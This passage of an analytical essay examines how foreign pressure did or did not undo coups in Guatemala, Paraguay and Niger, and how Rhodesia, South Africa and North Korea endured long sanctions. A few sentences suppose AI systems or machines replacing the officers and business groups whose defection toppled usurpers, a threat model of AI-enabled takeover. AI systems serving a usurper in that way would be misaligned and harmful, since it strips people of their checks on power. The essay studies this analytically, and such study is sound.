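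Those doubts did not last. The country's main business federation, CACIF, feared boycotts and above all the loss of trade preferences, according to *After the Honeymoon, What Then?* (Martínez, 1993). Tourism had collapsed, and the currency's fall caused losses equivalent to more than $25 million in 13 days. Executives met in secret, set up anti-coup committees and sent teams to talk to the army and the US embassy, one of them told a reporter (*Business Leaders Come to Guatemala's Rescue*, Los Angeles Times, 1993). They also brought in unions and other popular groups, with which they had seldom agreed.

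The army had its own reason to care about foreign opinion, because it was fighting a guerrilla war and the widespread belief abroad that it stood behind the coup helped the guerrillas' case. A military analyst told Martínez that only a small group of senior officers had supported Serrano. Younger officers began to organise against him, and an anonymous group calling itself "The Ethical Officers" claimed that 90 per cent of the officer corps opposed the coup. Nobody could check that figure, but it would have led hesitant officers to think that others opposed the coup too.

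The Roanoke Times' *Guatemalan Army Removes President* (1993) quotes Fernando Linares, an opposition congressman, as saying on the day Guatemala's President Serrano fell that the threat of an economic embargo had moved the army to act. *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that foreign condemnation and the threat of sanctions had strengthened Serrano's opponents at home, who then turned the armed forces against him. Neither Linares nor the commentary's writer had seen the generals deliberate, and Linares had an interest in portraying the army as reluctant.

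Serrano was also an unusually weak usurper. He had quarrelled with the Catholic Church, the unions, the press and big business, and Martínez thinks the army could easily withdraw its support. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* lists Guatemala among several self-coups that failed because the armed forces refused to back them. Foreign pressure helps explain why the generals abandoned Serrano within a week and could not keep his deputy in power either, though it does not explain his weakness.

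The army lost its preferred president but kept much of its power. De León's first defence minister was a general whom many suspected of helping to plan the coup, and De León needed three weeks to replace him.

In Guatemala, the United States cut aid but never had to carry out its threat of trade sanctions. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who also co-wrote the Hufbauer study of sanctions, made this point in *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (Center for Global Development, 2009), which compares Guatemala with Honduras, where soldiers had just expelled the elected president. The United States suspended a small amount of aid to Honduras and did not mention trade sanctions. The ousted president never returned to office.

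Business owners may put pressure on soldiers even when no foreign government makes threats. In *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, Chacha and Powell (2016) studied more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010. They argue that coups frighten investors and trading partners and that officers manage complex economies poorly, so officers have reason to hand over power quickly where much depends on trade and contracts. Two measures predicted a return to democracy far better than the factors researchers usually cite: dependence on trade, and the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than in cash, which is a rough sign of how far they trust contracts.

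Such handovers are still the exception. Between 16 and 25 per cent of the governments that followed coups had become democratic by the fifth year, depending on the definition of democracy. Countries with large trade and trusted banks also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the economic ties may not fully explain the handovers.

### Paraguay, April 1996

On 22 April 1996 President Juan Carlos Wasmosy of Paraguay ordered the army commander, General Lino Oviedo, to retire. Oviedo refused and demanded that Wasmosy resign instead. Paraguay's 35-year dictatorship had ended only in 1989, and Wasmosy was the first freely elected civilian president since. Wasmosy considered resigning and took refuge at the US embassy that night.

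Foreign governments reacted within hours. The United States suspended military aid. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, Paraguay's partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, made clear they would not deal with a government Oviedo had installed. The OAS secretary-general, César Gaviria, flew to Asunción the next day. The navy and air force stayed loyal to the president, and young people gathered in the streets to support him.

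Wasmosy then offered to make Oviedo defence minister if he left the army. Oviedo gave up his command on 24 April. After protests from Congress and the crowds, Wasmosy withdrew the offer, leaving Oviedo with neither post.

Foreign diplomats put much of their effort into persuading Wasmosy not to resign. This mattered as much as warning the general, because a president who resigns under threat gives the plotters a legal succession and leaves loyal officers with nobody to defend. Officers outside Oviedo's command could also see that his victory could endanger the economy, since Paraguay has no coast and depends heavily on Brazil and Argentina for trade and transport. Two months later the Mercosur presidents declared that members had to be democracies, and in 1998 they adopted a protocol with a procedure for suspending members that broke this rule.

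### Niger since July 2023

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard of Niger, under General Abdourahmane Tchiani, detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The army command backed the guard the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between units. Singh's theory predicts this behaviour. Neighbouring countries did not announce their main response until three days later.

On 30 July the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum and threatened to use force. Its members closed their borders with Niger, stopped commercial and financial transactions, and froze the country's assets in regional banks. Niger was especially exposed because it shares a currency, the CFA franc, and a central bank with seven other countries. That bank also cut off the government's access to the regional market where it sold its bonds. Nigeria, which had provided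 most of Niger's electricity, stopped supplying it.

The damage was quick and severe. Blackouts spread, food prices jumped, medicines ran short, and lorries carrying aid and goods queued on the Benin side of the border. The government cut its 2023 budget by about 40 per cent. It could not pay its bondholders, and by early 2024 it had missed around $500 million in payments.

After the deadline passed, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare but never sent it. Mali and Burkina Faso, whose military rulers had taken power in coups, had announced that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. Nigeria's Senate had urged its president to find a peaceful solution.

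Tchiani's government presented the sanctions as an attack by foreigners, and thousands of supporters filled a stadium in the capital on the day the ultimatum expired. Brewer's guide for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that people in Niger criticized the closing of the Nigerian border. The sanctions gave them a grievance against ECOWAS when they might have blamed the generals.

In January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. On 24 February the bloc reopened the borders, released the frozen assets and lifted most of its other economic sanctions, citing humanitarian reasons. Bazoum was still in detention. Two months later China's state oil company agreed to advance Niger $400 million against future oil deliveries.

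Niger's junta expelled French troops in 2023 and American troops in 2024, and brought in Russian instructors. The country's departure from ECOWAS took effect in January 2025, and in March Tchiani became president for a renewable five-year term. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations classified the coup as consolidated, with elections repeatedly delayed and American restrictions on aid still in force.

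### Why Niger's junta survived

Niger suffered far more economic damage than Guatemala or Paraguay, yet its ruler stayed in power, partly because its neighbours were divided. Central American governments were united against the 1993 seizure of power in Guatemala, and Paraguay's two large neighbours both opposed Oviedo. Of Niger's seven neighbours, only Nigeria and Benin enforced the border closure. Mali and Burkina Faso offered to fight for the junta, and convoys brought in goods through Burkina Faso.

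The generals in Niger could also turn to Russia, which could supply weapons and instructors, and to China, which had already invested in the country's oil. Serrano and Oviedo had no comparable patron, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States was the main source of money and military training in the region.

The people who would lose most from foreign refusal also had more influence over the military in Guatemala than in Niger. Guatemala's exporters sold to the United States, had an organisation that could act within days, and could talk to generals. Traders in Niger's border towns lost their income too, but they had no such influence over the officers, who had already united. Brewer adds that freezing coup leaders' personal assets seldom works in poor countries, because few of these leaders keep money in the international financial system.

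In both successes, foreign pressure worked by changing the minds of people inside the country who could still stop the usurper. Serrano fell when businessmen and officers decided that he would cost them too much, and Oviedo failed when the president and the other services decided not to give in. Foreign pressure could not work this way if AI had already replaced those people.

It is unclear from these three cases which difference mattered most, because neighbours, patrons and domestic groups all favoured the junta in Niger and all worked against Serrano and Oviedo. Foreign governments also threatened Serrano and Oviedo before the armed forces had taken a side, while ECOWAS threatened Tchiani after Niger's had.

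Force can succeed where economic threats fail, if it arrives in time. In January 2017, ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia after Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave office, and he accepted exile. In Benin in December 2025, soldiers attempting a coup failed to capture the president, and loyal units kept control of the main institutions. Nigeria bombed the plotters' positions at the Beninese president's request, and the coup collapsed within hours. Brewer concludes from such cases that military threats work only when someone is prepared to act on them. She also recommends offering a way out, such as amnesty or exile, though a comfortable exile makes the next attempt less risky.

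### Standing rules against coups

Rules that apply automatically could make deterrence more credible, because a plotter cannot hope to persuade foreign ministers to make an exception. Africa has the most developed system. Under the African Union's Lomé Declaration of 2000 and its later charter on democracy, the AU suspends a member after an unconstitutional change of government. The perpetrators have six months to restore constitutional order and face travel bans and asset freezes if they refuse. They may not stand in the elections held to restore it. ECOWAS adopted similar rules in 2001. The OAS charter of the same year also condemns breaks in the democratic order, but leaves the response to negotiation.

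The American rule is section 7008 of the annual law that funds foreign aid. It bars aid to a government when the military has overthrown a "duly elected" leader or played a decisive part in the overthrow. Democracy programmes and aid through third parties, such as humanitarian groups, may continue. The secretary of state can lift the restrictions only by certifying that a democratically elected government has taken office. Since the 2023 budget year, the secretary has also been able to waive them for a particular programme on national security grounds.

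Between 2020 and 2025 the AU suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. It did not suspend Chad, where the army broke the constitution's rules of succession in 2021 to install the dead president's son. The American restrictions have covered fewer cases and have often come late.

| Seizure of power | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1989 | US aid restrictions | Still in force in July 2026 |
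| Egypt, 2013 | AU suspension; no US decision on whether it was a coup | AU readmitted Egypt in 2014, after the coup leader won the presidency |
| Mali, 2020 | AU suspension and US aid restrictions | US restrictions still in force |
| Myanmar, 2021 | US aid restrictions | Still in force |
| Guinea, 2021 | AU and ECOWAS sanctions | Both lifted them after the coup leader won an election in December 2025 |
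| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | AU suspension; US waited 25 days to declare a coup | US restrictions still in force |
| Niger, 2023 | AU suspension; US restrictions after 76 days | US restrictions still in force |
| Gabon, 2023 | AU suspension and US aid restrictions | US waiver for maritime security in 2024; AU and US lifted their measures after the coup leader won an election in 2025 |

American officials sometimes have a good reason to delay calling a takeover a coup. Using the word while the attempt is unfinished can make it look like a success and discourage the ousted leader's supporters. Officials also delay to keep military bases or bargaining power. In Niger, they spent those 76 days negotiating with the generals over a transition, but they didn't get one and lost the bases.

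Chacha and Powell cite work by Powell and others suggesting that the AU's ban makes soldiers less likely to attempt coups, and a study by Issaka Souaré which found that coup leaders hold power for a shorter time where the AU penalises them. Both findings predate the run of African coups that began in 2020. Those coups show that many officers were willing to accept the penalties, though they do not prove that the AU's rules stopped working.

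The African Union's handling of Gabon and Guinea has probably weakened the deterrent further. The AU's charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore constitutional order, yet Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon and Mamady Doumbouya of Guinea both stood and won, and the AU readmitted their countries. An officer planning a coup elsewhere could now expect his country to be suspended for two to four years and then readmitted with him as president.

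The American rule also doesn't cover self-coups, because it applies when soldiers remove an elected leader, and in a self-coup the leader stays in office. When President Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021, the United States and European governments urged a return to constitutional order and later attached conditions to some of their aid. No automatic aid cut-off forced an early decision, and Saied gradually consolidated his power while they considered what to do.

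## Rhodesia, South Africa and North Korea under long isolation

If a ruler survives the first weeks, foreign governments that still object can only try to wear him down. Rhodesia, South Africa and North Korea each spent more than a decade under heavy restrictions, and each tried to make at home what it could no longer easily buy abroad. Rhodesia's white rulers held out for 14 years. South Africa's held out through some three decades of slowly growing pressure, and North Korea's ruling family is still in power.

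### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

Southern Rhodesia was a self-governing British colony with a little over 200,000 whites and more than four million Africans. Its prime minister, Ian Smith, won an election in May 1965 in which most voters were white. On 11 November he declared independence to stop Britain from insisting on majority rule, and scrapped the constitution under which he had taken office. In that respect he carried out a self-coup. No state recognised Rhodesia's independence, although South Africa and Portugal kept representatives in its capital, Salisbury.

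Britain froze Rhodesia's assets in London, expelled it from the group of countries that used sterling for their payments, and stopped buying its tobacco. The UN Security Council imposed a binding ban on some trade in December 1966 and extended it to almost all trade in May 1968. According to Mlambo (2005), in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*, the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected the economy to collapse in "weeks rather than months". He had reason to, since exports came to about 40 per cent of national income, tobacco made up nearly a third of exports, and Britain supplied 30 per cent of imports. Galtung thought sanctions worked best on countries like this, which traded heavily and had one main partner and one main product.

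Smith's government had known since October 1964 that sanctions would follow a declaration of independence. Before making the declaration, it waited for farmers to sell the year's tobacco crop, built up stocks of petrol and vehicles, and moved more than half its foreign reserves out of London. Afterwards it defaulted on more than £160 million of loans that Britain had guaranteed. Rhodesia had been paying more to Britain each year than it received, so the financial break saved it foreign currency.

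### How goods reached Rhodesia

South Africa refused to join the sanctions, as did Portugal, which still ruled neighbouring Mozambique. The CIA's *The Republic of Rhodesia* (1970) describes how both supplied false certificates of origin and mixed Rhodesian products with their own. South Africa had re-exported no pig iron in the three years before the UN's binding sanctions, but it reported re-exporting about 170,000 tons a year in 1967 and 1968. The Royal Navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop oil deliveries, so suppliers used other routes. Rhodesia's oil consumption fell by a quarter in 1966 and then grew by about 4 per cent a year, almost entirely on supplies through South Africa.

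Sanctions worked better on goods that inspectors could trace. Rhodesian tobacco is easy to identify, and exports of it fell from more than $135 million in 1965 to about $30 million in 1968, while copper and pig iron sold almost as before. Two car plants closed because they could not import body kits, and the national airline could not buy Boeing 737s.

Helping Rhodesia cost South Africa very little, because it gave few credits and no preferential prices, and its traders earned money as middlemen. Traders elsewhere also profited, because Rhodesia sold cheaply and paid extra for imports. Obeying the sanctions cost governments money. The Soviet Union, the main alternative source of chrome ore, raised its price from about $32 a ton in 1967 to more than $55 by early 1970. From 1972 the United States let its companies buy Rhodesian chrome again, despite the UN ban. According to Mlambo, the Soviet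 Union was itself importing Rhodesian chrome through Mozambique while publicly supporting the Africans fighting Smith.

### Growth and manufacturing by year

The table shows the yearly change in Rhodesia's output, adjusted for inflation. Figures up to 1969 come from the CIA estimates, with manufacturing adjusted by the price index for the whole economy. Figures from 1971 on come from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Neither source includes growth for 1970, and the two series may not be exactly comparable.

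| Year | Whole economy | Manufacturing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1966 | −5.1% | −11.3% |
| 1967 | +5.2% | +9.1% |
| 1968 | +3.1% | +8.5% |
| 1969 | +7.1% | +7.0% |
| 1971 | +12.6% | +3.4% |
| 1972 | +9.4% | +14.8% |
| 1973 | +2.9% | +8.1% |
| 1974 | +9.1% | +7.5% |
| 1975 | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| 1976 | −2.0% | −6.0% |
| 1977 | −7.1% | −5.2% |
| 1978 | −3.1% | −1.2% |
| 1979 | +0.3% | +8.8% |

The growth before 1975 came partly from import substitution, which meant making at home what Rhodesia had bought abroad. The government gave import licences only for goods that local firms could not make, and exchange controls kept profits in the country, where they helped to pay for new factories. Imports fell from 35 per cent of output in 1965 to 28 per cent in 1968. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) argued that this policy succeeded because the imperfect blockade protected Rhodesian factories from foreign competitors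 but still let them obtain machines and materials. The economist Roger Riddell attributed only about 30 per cent of the growth in manufacturing between 1964 and 1978 to import substitution, and 61 per cent to rising demand inside the country.

The early figures make Rhodesia's economy look stronger than it was. In November 1969 the British government pointed out that they included goods that were only added to stockpiles (Hansard, 1969). It also argued that output should be compared with what Rhodesia would have produced without sanctions. Nobody can observe that, and estimates of the loss differ widely. Eddie Cross, the chief economist of Rhodesia's agricultural marketing authority, thought that income per person in 1979 would have been 42 per cent higher without sanctions. Hufbauer and Schott put the cost at $130 million a year, which equalled about 11 per cent of Rhodesia's output in 1969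 and 5 per cent in 1975, though some writers treat it as marginal.

### After Mozambique's independence

Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974, and Mozambique became independent in June 1975 under a government that supported Rhodesia's guerrillas. Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia in March 1976, which cut Rhodesia off from the port of Beira, according to Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0146*. The closure cost Mozambique at least $50 million a year in lost transit and rail income, according to Time's *Mozambique*. Rhodesia now depended on South Africa for almost all its access to the sea.

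The guerrillas had fought a small war in the north, where they had to cross the Zambezi River and empty bush, but they could now enter along the whole eastern border. Defence spending rose from 25 per cent of the government's budget in 1975 to 40 per cent in 1978. White men aged 18 to 38 had to spend up to half of each year on military duty, which took them away from their jobs. The CIA had warned in 1970 that a shortage of skilled workers, nearly all of them white, would be Rhodesia's main economic problem. Between 1976 and 1979, some 41,000 more whites left than arrived, from a white population of roughly a quarter of a million.

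Rhodesia's economy shrank by about 13 per cent between 1974 and 1978, while its population grew by more than 3 per cent a year. Sanctions were only one cause. World oil prices had risen steeply, Rhodesia's customers were in recession, and the war was destroying farms and closing roads. But Rhodesia also paid middlemen extra for oil and lacked foreign currency for spare parts as its factory machines wore out.

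### What ended white rule in Rhodesia

South Africa began pressing Smith to negotiate in late 1974. In September 1976, after talks in Pretoria with the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, Smith accepted the principle of majority rule (South African History Online). Miller (2016) argues in *History lesson* that Vorster was gambling on earning American goodwill, which his government badly needed after the Soweto uprising that June. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, later wrote in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* that South Africa held "the key" to enforcing the sanctions. He doubted that it would use its position, though it had done so in 1976.

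In 1978 Smith tried to limit his concessions by agreeing to share power with two African groups that had no part in the guerrilla war. In 1979 a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, took office under a constitution that left whites in effective control of the army, police and civil service. No state recognised this government either, and the UN kept its sanctions. The war continued, and according to an army briefing, 3,900 well-trained troops faced 12,400 guerrillas. All sides negotiated a settlement at Lancaster House in London at the end of 1979. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe won the election that followed, and Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

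Scholars who think sanctions on Rhodesia failed, such as Harry Strack and Robin Renwick, stress how long white rule survived them. Others, including William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt, reply that the governments imposing them did eventually get majority rule. Mlambo sides with Minter and Schmidt but holds that sanctions were not the most important cause of the settlement.

The timing suggests that the war and South African pressure, more than sanctions, led Smith to concede. He conceded nothing of substance while the economy was growing, and he accepted majority rule in principle a few months after Mozambique closed its border, at a meeting with South Africa's prime minister, Vorster. Sanctions still strengthened both pressures. Vorster could threaten Smith only because Rhodesia had almost no other supplier, and Rhodesia fought the war with few helicopters and ageing aircraft because it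 could not easily buy new ones.

Recognition mattered too. Smith wrote in his memoirs that he agreed to talks with the guerrillas because their support among Africans was growing and because Western governments were unwilling to offend African states by recognising Rhodesia's independence. The Taliban have done without formal recognition, but Smith had declared independence in order to have other states accept it, so their refusal put more pressure on him than on the Taliban.

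### South Africa's oil and the price of replacing it

South Africa was an established state with a recognised government. Under apartheid, its white government separated people by race and denied the black majority the vote. Foreign governments gradually restricted their dealings with it. The UN called for an arms embargo in 1963 and made it binding in 1977. Arab oil producers stopped selling to South Africa in 1973, and Iran, which had supplied about nine tenths of South Africa's crude oil, stopped after its 1979 revolution. The Security Council never made an oil embargo binding. In 1986 the European Community and the United States banned new investment in South Africa and imports of some of its goods.

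South Africa had plenty of coal and almost no oil. Sasol, a company that the state had founded, had been making fuel from coal since 1955:

1. It heated the coal with steam and oxygen under pressure, which produced a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen.
2. It cleaned this gas and passed it over an iron catalyst, on which the two gases combined into longer molecules like those in crude oil.
3. It refined the result into petrol, diesel and chemicals.

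The South African government ordered a much larger plant to make fuel from coal after the Arab embargo, and another after the Iranian revolution. By the mid-1980s Sasol supplied roughly a third of the country's liquid fuel or a little more, though estimates vary. The plants cost billions of dollars. When world oil prices collapsed in 1986, fuel from coal became far more expensive than imported fuel, and the state protected Sasol from the difference. Fluor, an American company, managed construction of the two large plants, and the equipment that turned coal into gas was a West German design.

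The rest of South Africa's oil arrived in tankers whose owners concealed the destination, through traders who charged extra for the risk. South Africa never ran out of oil, but President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for it between 1973 and 1984 than it would normally have spent.

The arms industry had a similar history. South Africa built its own howitzers and rebuilt its French fighter jets, with design help from a Canadian engineer's company and from Israel. It could not easily get complete new aircraft, and by the late 1980s its air force was struggling against newer Soviet models over Angola.

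### The banks' refusal in 1985

South Africa could not produce foreign capital at home. Its government and companies had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, often as trade credits, according to Country Studies' *Structure of the Economy*. By 1985 the country owed foreigners about $24 billion, with well over half due within a year. Such a debt is manageable as long as lenders keep renewing their loans.

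Black townships had been in revolt since September 1984, and Botha declared a state of emergency in parts of the country in July 1985. At the end of that month Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing its loans to South African borrowers. No government had ordered it to. Its executives thought the political risk too high and were under pressure from shareholders and customers who opposed apartheid. Other banks followed, since each had reason to get its money out before South Africa's dollars ran short. Many people expected Botha to announce reforms in a speech on 15 August. He announced almost none, and the rand fell to a record low. The government closed the currency and stock markets for several days, and on 1 September it suspended repayment of about $14 billion of debt.

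The creditors agreed the following year to accept slow repayment. But South Africa could get few new long-term loans, and it had to export more than it imported to pay off the old ones. Whenever the economy grew quickly, imports rose and used up the money needed for debt payments, so the government had to slow growth again. In 1989 the governor of the central bank, Gerhard de Kock, warned that South Africa would probably remain an exporter of capital unless it made adequate political reforms.

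Business leaders reacted sooner. On 13 September 1985, less than two weeks after the standstill began, Gavin Relly, chairman of the mining company Anglo American, led a group of businessmen and editors to Zambia, where they met leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement to which the imprisoned Nelson Mandela belonged. Botha had opposed the meeting.

### The dispute over apartheid's end

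President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later. South Africans of all races voted in April 1994, and the ANC won.

Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role in the country's political change, which came years after governments imposed them. The sanctions did limited economic damage, and he suggests that their main effect was psychological. He does not rule them out as a cause, but he thinks the collapse of the communist bloc is a better explanation. The ANC had depended on Soviet support, and white governments had long argued that majority rule would bring communism to South Africa, an argument that lost most of its force in 1989.

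Other critics go further and claim that the sanctions helped white South Africans. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* cites the economist Thomas Hazlett, who noted that growth accelerated after the 1986 sanctions and that local businesses gained at least $5 billion to $10 billion by buying the assets of departing Western firms cheaply. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* reported that most producers had found new markets and that import substitution had briefly stimulated the economy. Both publications opposed sanctions on principle. Growth did rise from about zero in 1986 to about 4 per cent in 1988, but the economy then shrank every year from 1990 to 1992.

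Mandela told *Time* magazine in 1993 that he had no doubt sanctions had hastened the end of apartheid, according to WHYY's *Mandela’s South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. He was well placed to judge because he knew the men he had negotiated with, but he may have been biased because his movement had campaigned for sanctions for decades.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating all the foreign measures as one. The trade sanctions of 1986 were partial and began after the crisis. In 1985 the banks had suddenly cut off foreign credit, which South Africa could not make or smuggle, and the businessmen travelled to Zambia within weeks. Critics who date the pressure from 1986 leave out this credit cutoff, which probably did the most damage. Levy's point about the delay still stands, because four and a half years passed between the debt standstill and Mandela's release,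 and Botha spent most of them tightening repression.

The debt, the township revolt and the strikes by black workers meant that De Klerk could not expect to go on as before, and the collapse of communism helps explain why he acted when he did. White voters' fear of renewed isolation also influenced events. In March 1992 De Klerk asked them in a referendum whether to continue negotiations, and his campaign warned that a "no" would bring back sanctions. Nearly 69 per cent voted "yes".

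### North Korea: self-reliance on Soviet supplies

In 1955 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first leader, began to promote *juche*, usually translated as self-reliance. The doctrine held that the country should depend on no foreign power in politics, the economy or defence. At that time the Soviet Union, China and eastern European countries were rebuilding North Korea's cities and factories after the Korean War. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union accounted for more than half of North Korea's trade. It sold oil and machinery at low prices and accepted North Korean goods that would have been hard to sell elsewhere.

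In 1990 Moscow announced that North Korea would have to pay world prices in hard currency from 1991. By 1993 imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s average. North Korean farming relied on chemical fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps because the country has little good land. With less oil and fewer spare parts, fertiliser plants and power stations produced less, and harvests shrank. China made up part of the shortfall but cut its grain deliveries in 1994. Severe floods followed in 1995.

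Most careful estimates put the deaths from North Korea's famine of the mid to late 1990s at between 600,000 and one million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population. The state's ration system broke down in much of the country, and many people survived by trading in illegal markets. Foreign food aid helped, and much of it came from the United States, South Korea and Japan, which the government treated as enemies. The economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found that the government cut its own commercial food imports as the aid arrived, which freed foreign currency for other uses.

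Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il took over as the famine was beginning. He ruled until his death in 2011 and passed power to his son, Kim Jong Un. No foreign government planned the loss of Soviet supplies as a sanction, but few sanctions have been nearly as severe, and it did not remove the ruler.

### China, stolen cryptocurrency and Russia

China has supplied most of North Korea's imports since the 2000s, including crude oil through a pipeline under the border river. The UN imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 it banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its oil imports. China at first enforced the bans well enough that its recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 per cent in 2018. But it kept supplying crude oil, and UN investigators continued to report coal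 shipments and transfers of fuel between ships at sea.

North Korea then closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. Its recorded trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to about $0.3 billion in 2021, a steeper drop than any sanction had caused. The government stayed in power, though outsiders know little about how severe hunger became. It was able to go without most trade for two years by relying on stocks, its own harvests and oil that Chinese customs figures leave out.

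Stolen cryptocurrency has become one of North Korea's largest sources of foreign money. A UN panel of experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Chainalysis estimated that North Korean thefts totalled about $2 billion in 2025. The thieves often exchange the tokens for ordinary money through Chinese brokers who take a share, so North Korea still depends partly on foreign help to use what it steals.

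Russia became a major customer for North Korean arms after it ran short of ammunition in Ukraine. North Korea has sent it millions of artillery shells since 2023, as well as missiles, and in late 2024 it sent more than 10,000 soldiers. In October 2024 the researcher Olena Guseinova estimated that the arms sales were worth between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion. In return Russia has supplied oil, food and military technology. A monitoring group formed by the United States and its allies reported that Russia delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil between March and October 2024, although the UN allows North Korea only half a million a year from all countries. Russia had vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on the sanctions in March 2024. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years. In April 2025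 Russia and North Korea began building a road bridge over their border river and planned to open it in 2026.

### The three cases compared

| | Rhodesia | South Africa | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others withheld | Recognition, loans and nearly all legal trade | Arms, oil, bank credit and some trade | Cheap Soviet supplies from 1991; most legal exports from 2017 |
| Who withheld it | Britain and the UN | The UN, oil producers, foreign banks, the European Community and the United States | The Soviet Union, then the UN and the United States |
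| Who kept supplying | South Africa; Portuguese Mozambique until 1975 | Oil traders, Japan and other trading partners | China; food donors in the 1990s; Russia, especially since 2023 |
| What it made at home | Consumer goods, food, small arms | Fuel from coal, artillery | Nuclear weapons, missiles, much of its food |
| What it cost | Output fell by 13 per cent in 1974–78, along with war and recession | Dearer oil, capital flight and slow growth | Famine in the 1990s and lasting poverty |
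| What happened to the regime | Majority rule in 1980 | Elections for all races in 1994 | Still in power |

### Was self-sufficiency another state's supply?

Rhodesia made its own clothes and processed its own food, but its machines, its oil and much of its investment came from or through South Africa. The CIA concluded in 1970 that outsiders could add almost no pressure as long as Britain and others would not confront South Africa. Rhodesia had replaced its dependence on Britain with dependence on South Africa, which became a problem for Ian Smith when South Africa changed its mind about supporting him.

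North Korea was less self-reliant under Soviet support than its doctrine claimed. Even its nuclear programme began with a Soviet research reactor, and it later obtained centrifuge technology from a Pakistani smuggling network. But the regime survived the loss of Soviet support in the 1990s, although hundreds of thousands of people died, which counts against the idea that such a regime must fall when its supplier leaves. China and the food donors may have saved it, so nobody knows whether it could have lasted with no outside help.

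South Africa fits the claim least well. It had no patron, and its coal, gold and large industrial economy let it produce more for itself than Rhodesia or North Korea could. It relied on many profit-seeking sellers, which protected it from a change of policy by any single government but not from a fall in confidence among lenders, who all had the same reason to withdraw at once.

How much a ruler can rely on a supplier depends on the supplier's motives. South Africa could back Rhodesia at little risk to itself until the war there endangered South Africa's standing with the United States. China has much stronger reasons to keep North Korea going, because a collapse could send refugees across its border and bring American troops closer to it. China has tolerated nuclear tests that it condemned, which suggests that a supplier with a lot of leverage may be afraid to use it.

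### How the regimes passed on the cost

According to Christian von Soest's *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (2023), authoritarian governments under sanctions look for other trading partners and ways around the restrictions. At home, they redistribute scarce goods to their supporters, blame foreigners for the hardship and repress opponents.

All three governments shielded the people they relied on. Rhodesia spent about $90 million on subsidies for tobacco growers in the first few years, and emergency powers let it stop factories from dismissing workers. The CIA thought that incomes in 1967 and 1968 had probably shifted in favour of whites, while African income per person fell. North Korea gave the army and the capital priority for food. In South Africa, the gains from departing firms' assets went to companies owned by white businessmen.

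Blaming foreigners worked for a time in Rhodesia. Strack thought that sanctions had made whites more determined, and more whites arrived than left in nearly every year from 1967 to 1975. Their solidarity later gave way under military call-ups and landmines. Von Soest doubts that outside pressure alone often rallies people behind their government. He notes that Vladimir Putin's popularity rose in 2014 more because of the annexation of Crimea than because of the confrontation with the West that followed.

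Repression increased in all three countries. By late 1977 Rhodesia had moved more than 580,000 African villagers into guarded settlements to separate them from the guerrillas. South Africa detained tens of thousands of people without trial in the second half of the 1980s. North Korea ran prison camps and punished whole families for one member's offence. Von Soest reports solid evidence that sanctions generally lead to more repression, even when they target only particular people or industries.

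He also finds that sanctions work best when they hurt powerful groups that used to support the government. White Rhodesians could emigrate, and Smith lost soldiers and engineers when they did. South African businessmen could fly to Zambia and talk to the ANC, and white voters could keep or reject De Klerk. North Korea's officials and generals had no vote, no independent companies and no safe way to leave, so they had little opportunity to act against the ruler even during a famine. If Rhodesia's army had been made up of machines, emigration would not have weakened it, but the shortage of helicopters, spare parts and foreign currency would have.

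## What it costs a country to do without trade

Rhodesia, South Africa and North Korea all kept trading under sanctions, openly or in secret, so none of them shows what a ruler would lose if trade stopped altogether. Economists call a complete absence of trade autarky, and no modern country has fully reached it. Even in 2021, with its borders shut, North Korea still got oil from China.

Governments that worry about foreign pressure usually try to be self-sufficient in a few essential goods. Japan grows nearly all its own rice behind high tariffs, although foreign rice would be cheaper, but it imports most of its wheat and almost all its oil. This policy protects a country less than it seems to if domestic production also needs imports. Japan's rice farmers depend on imported fuel and raw materials for fertiliser.

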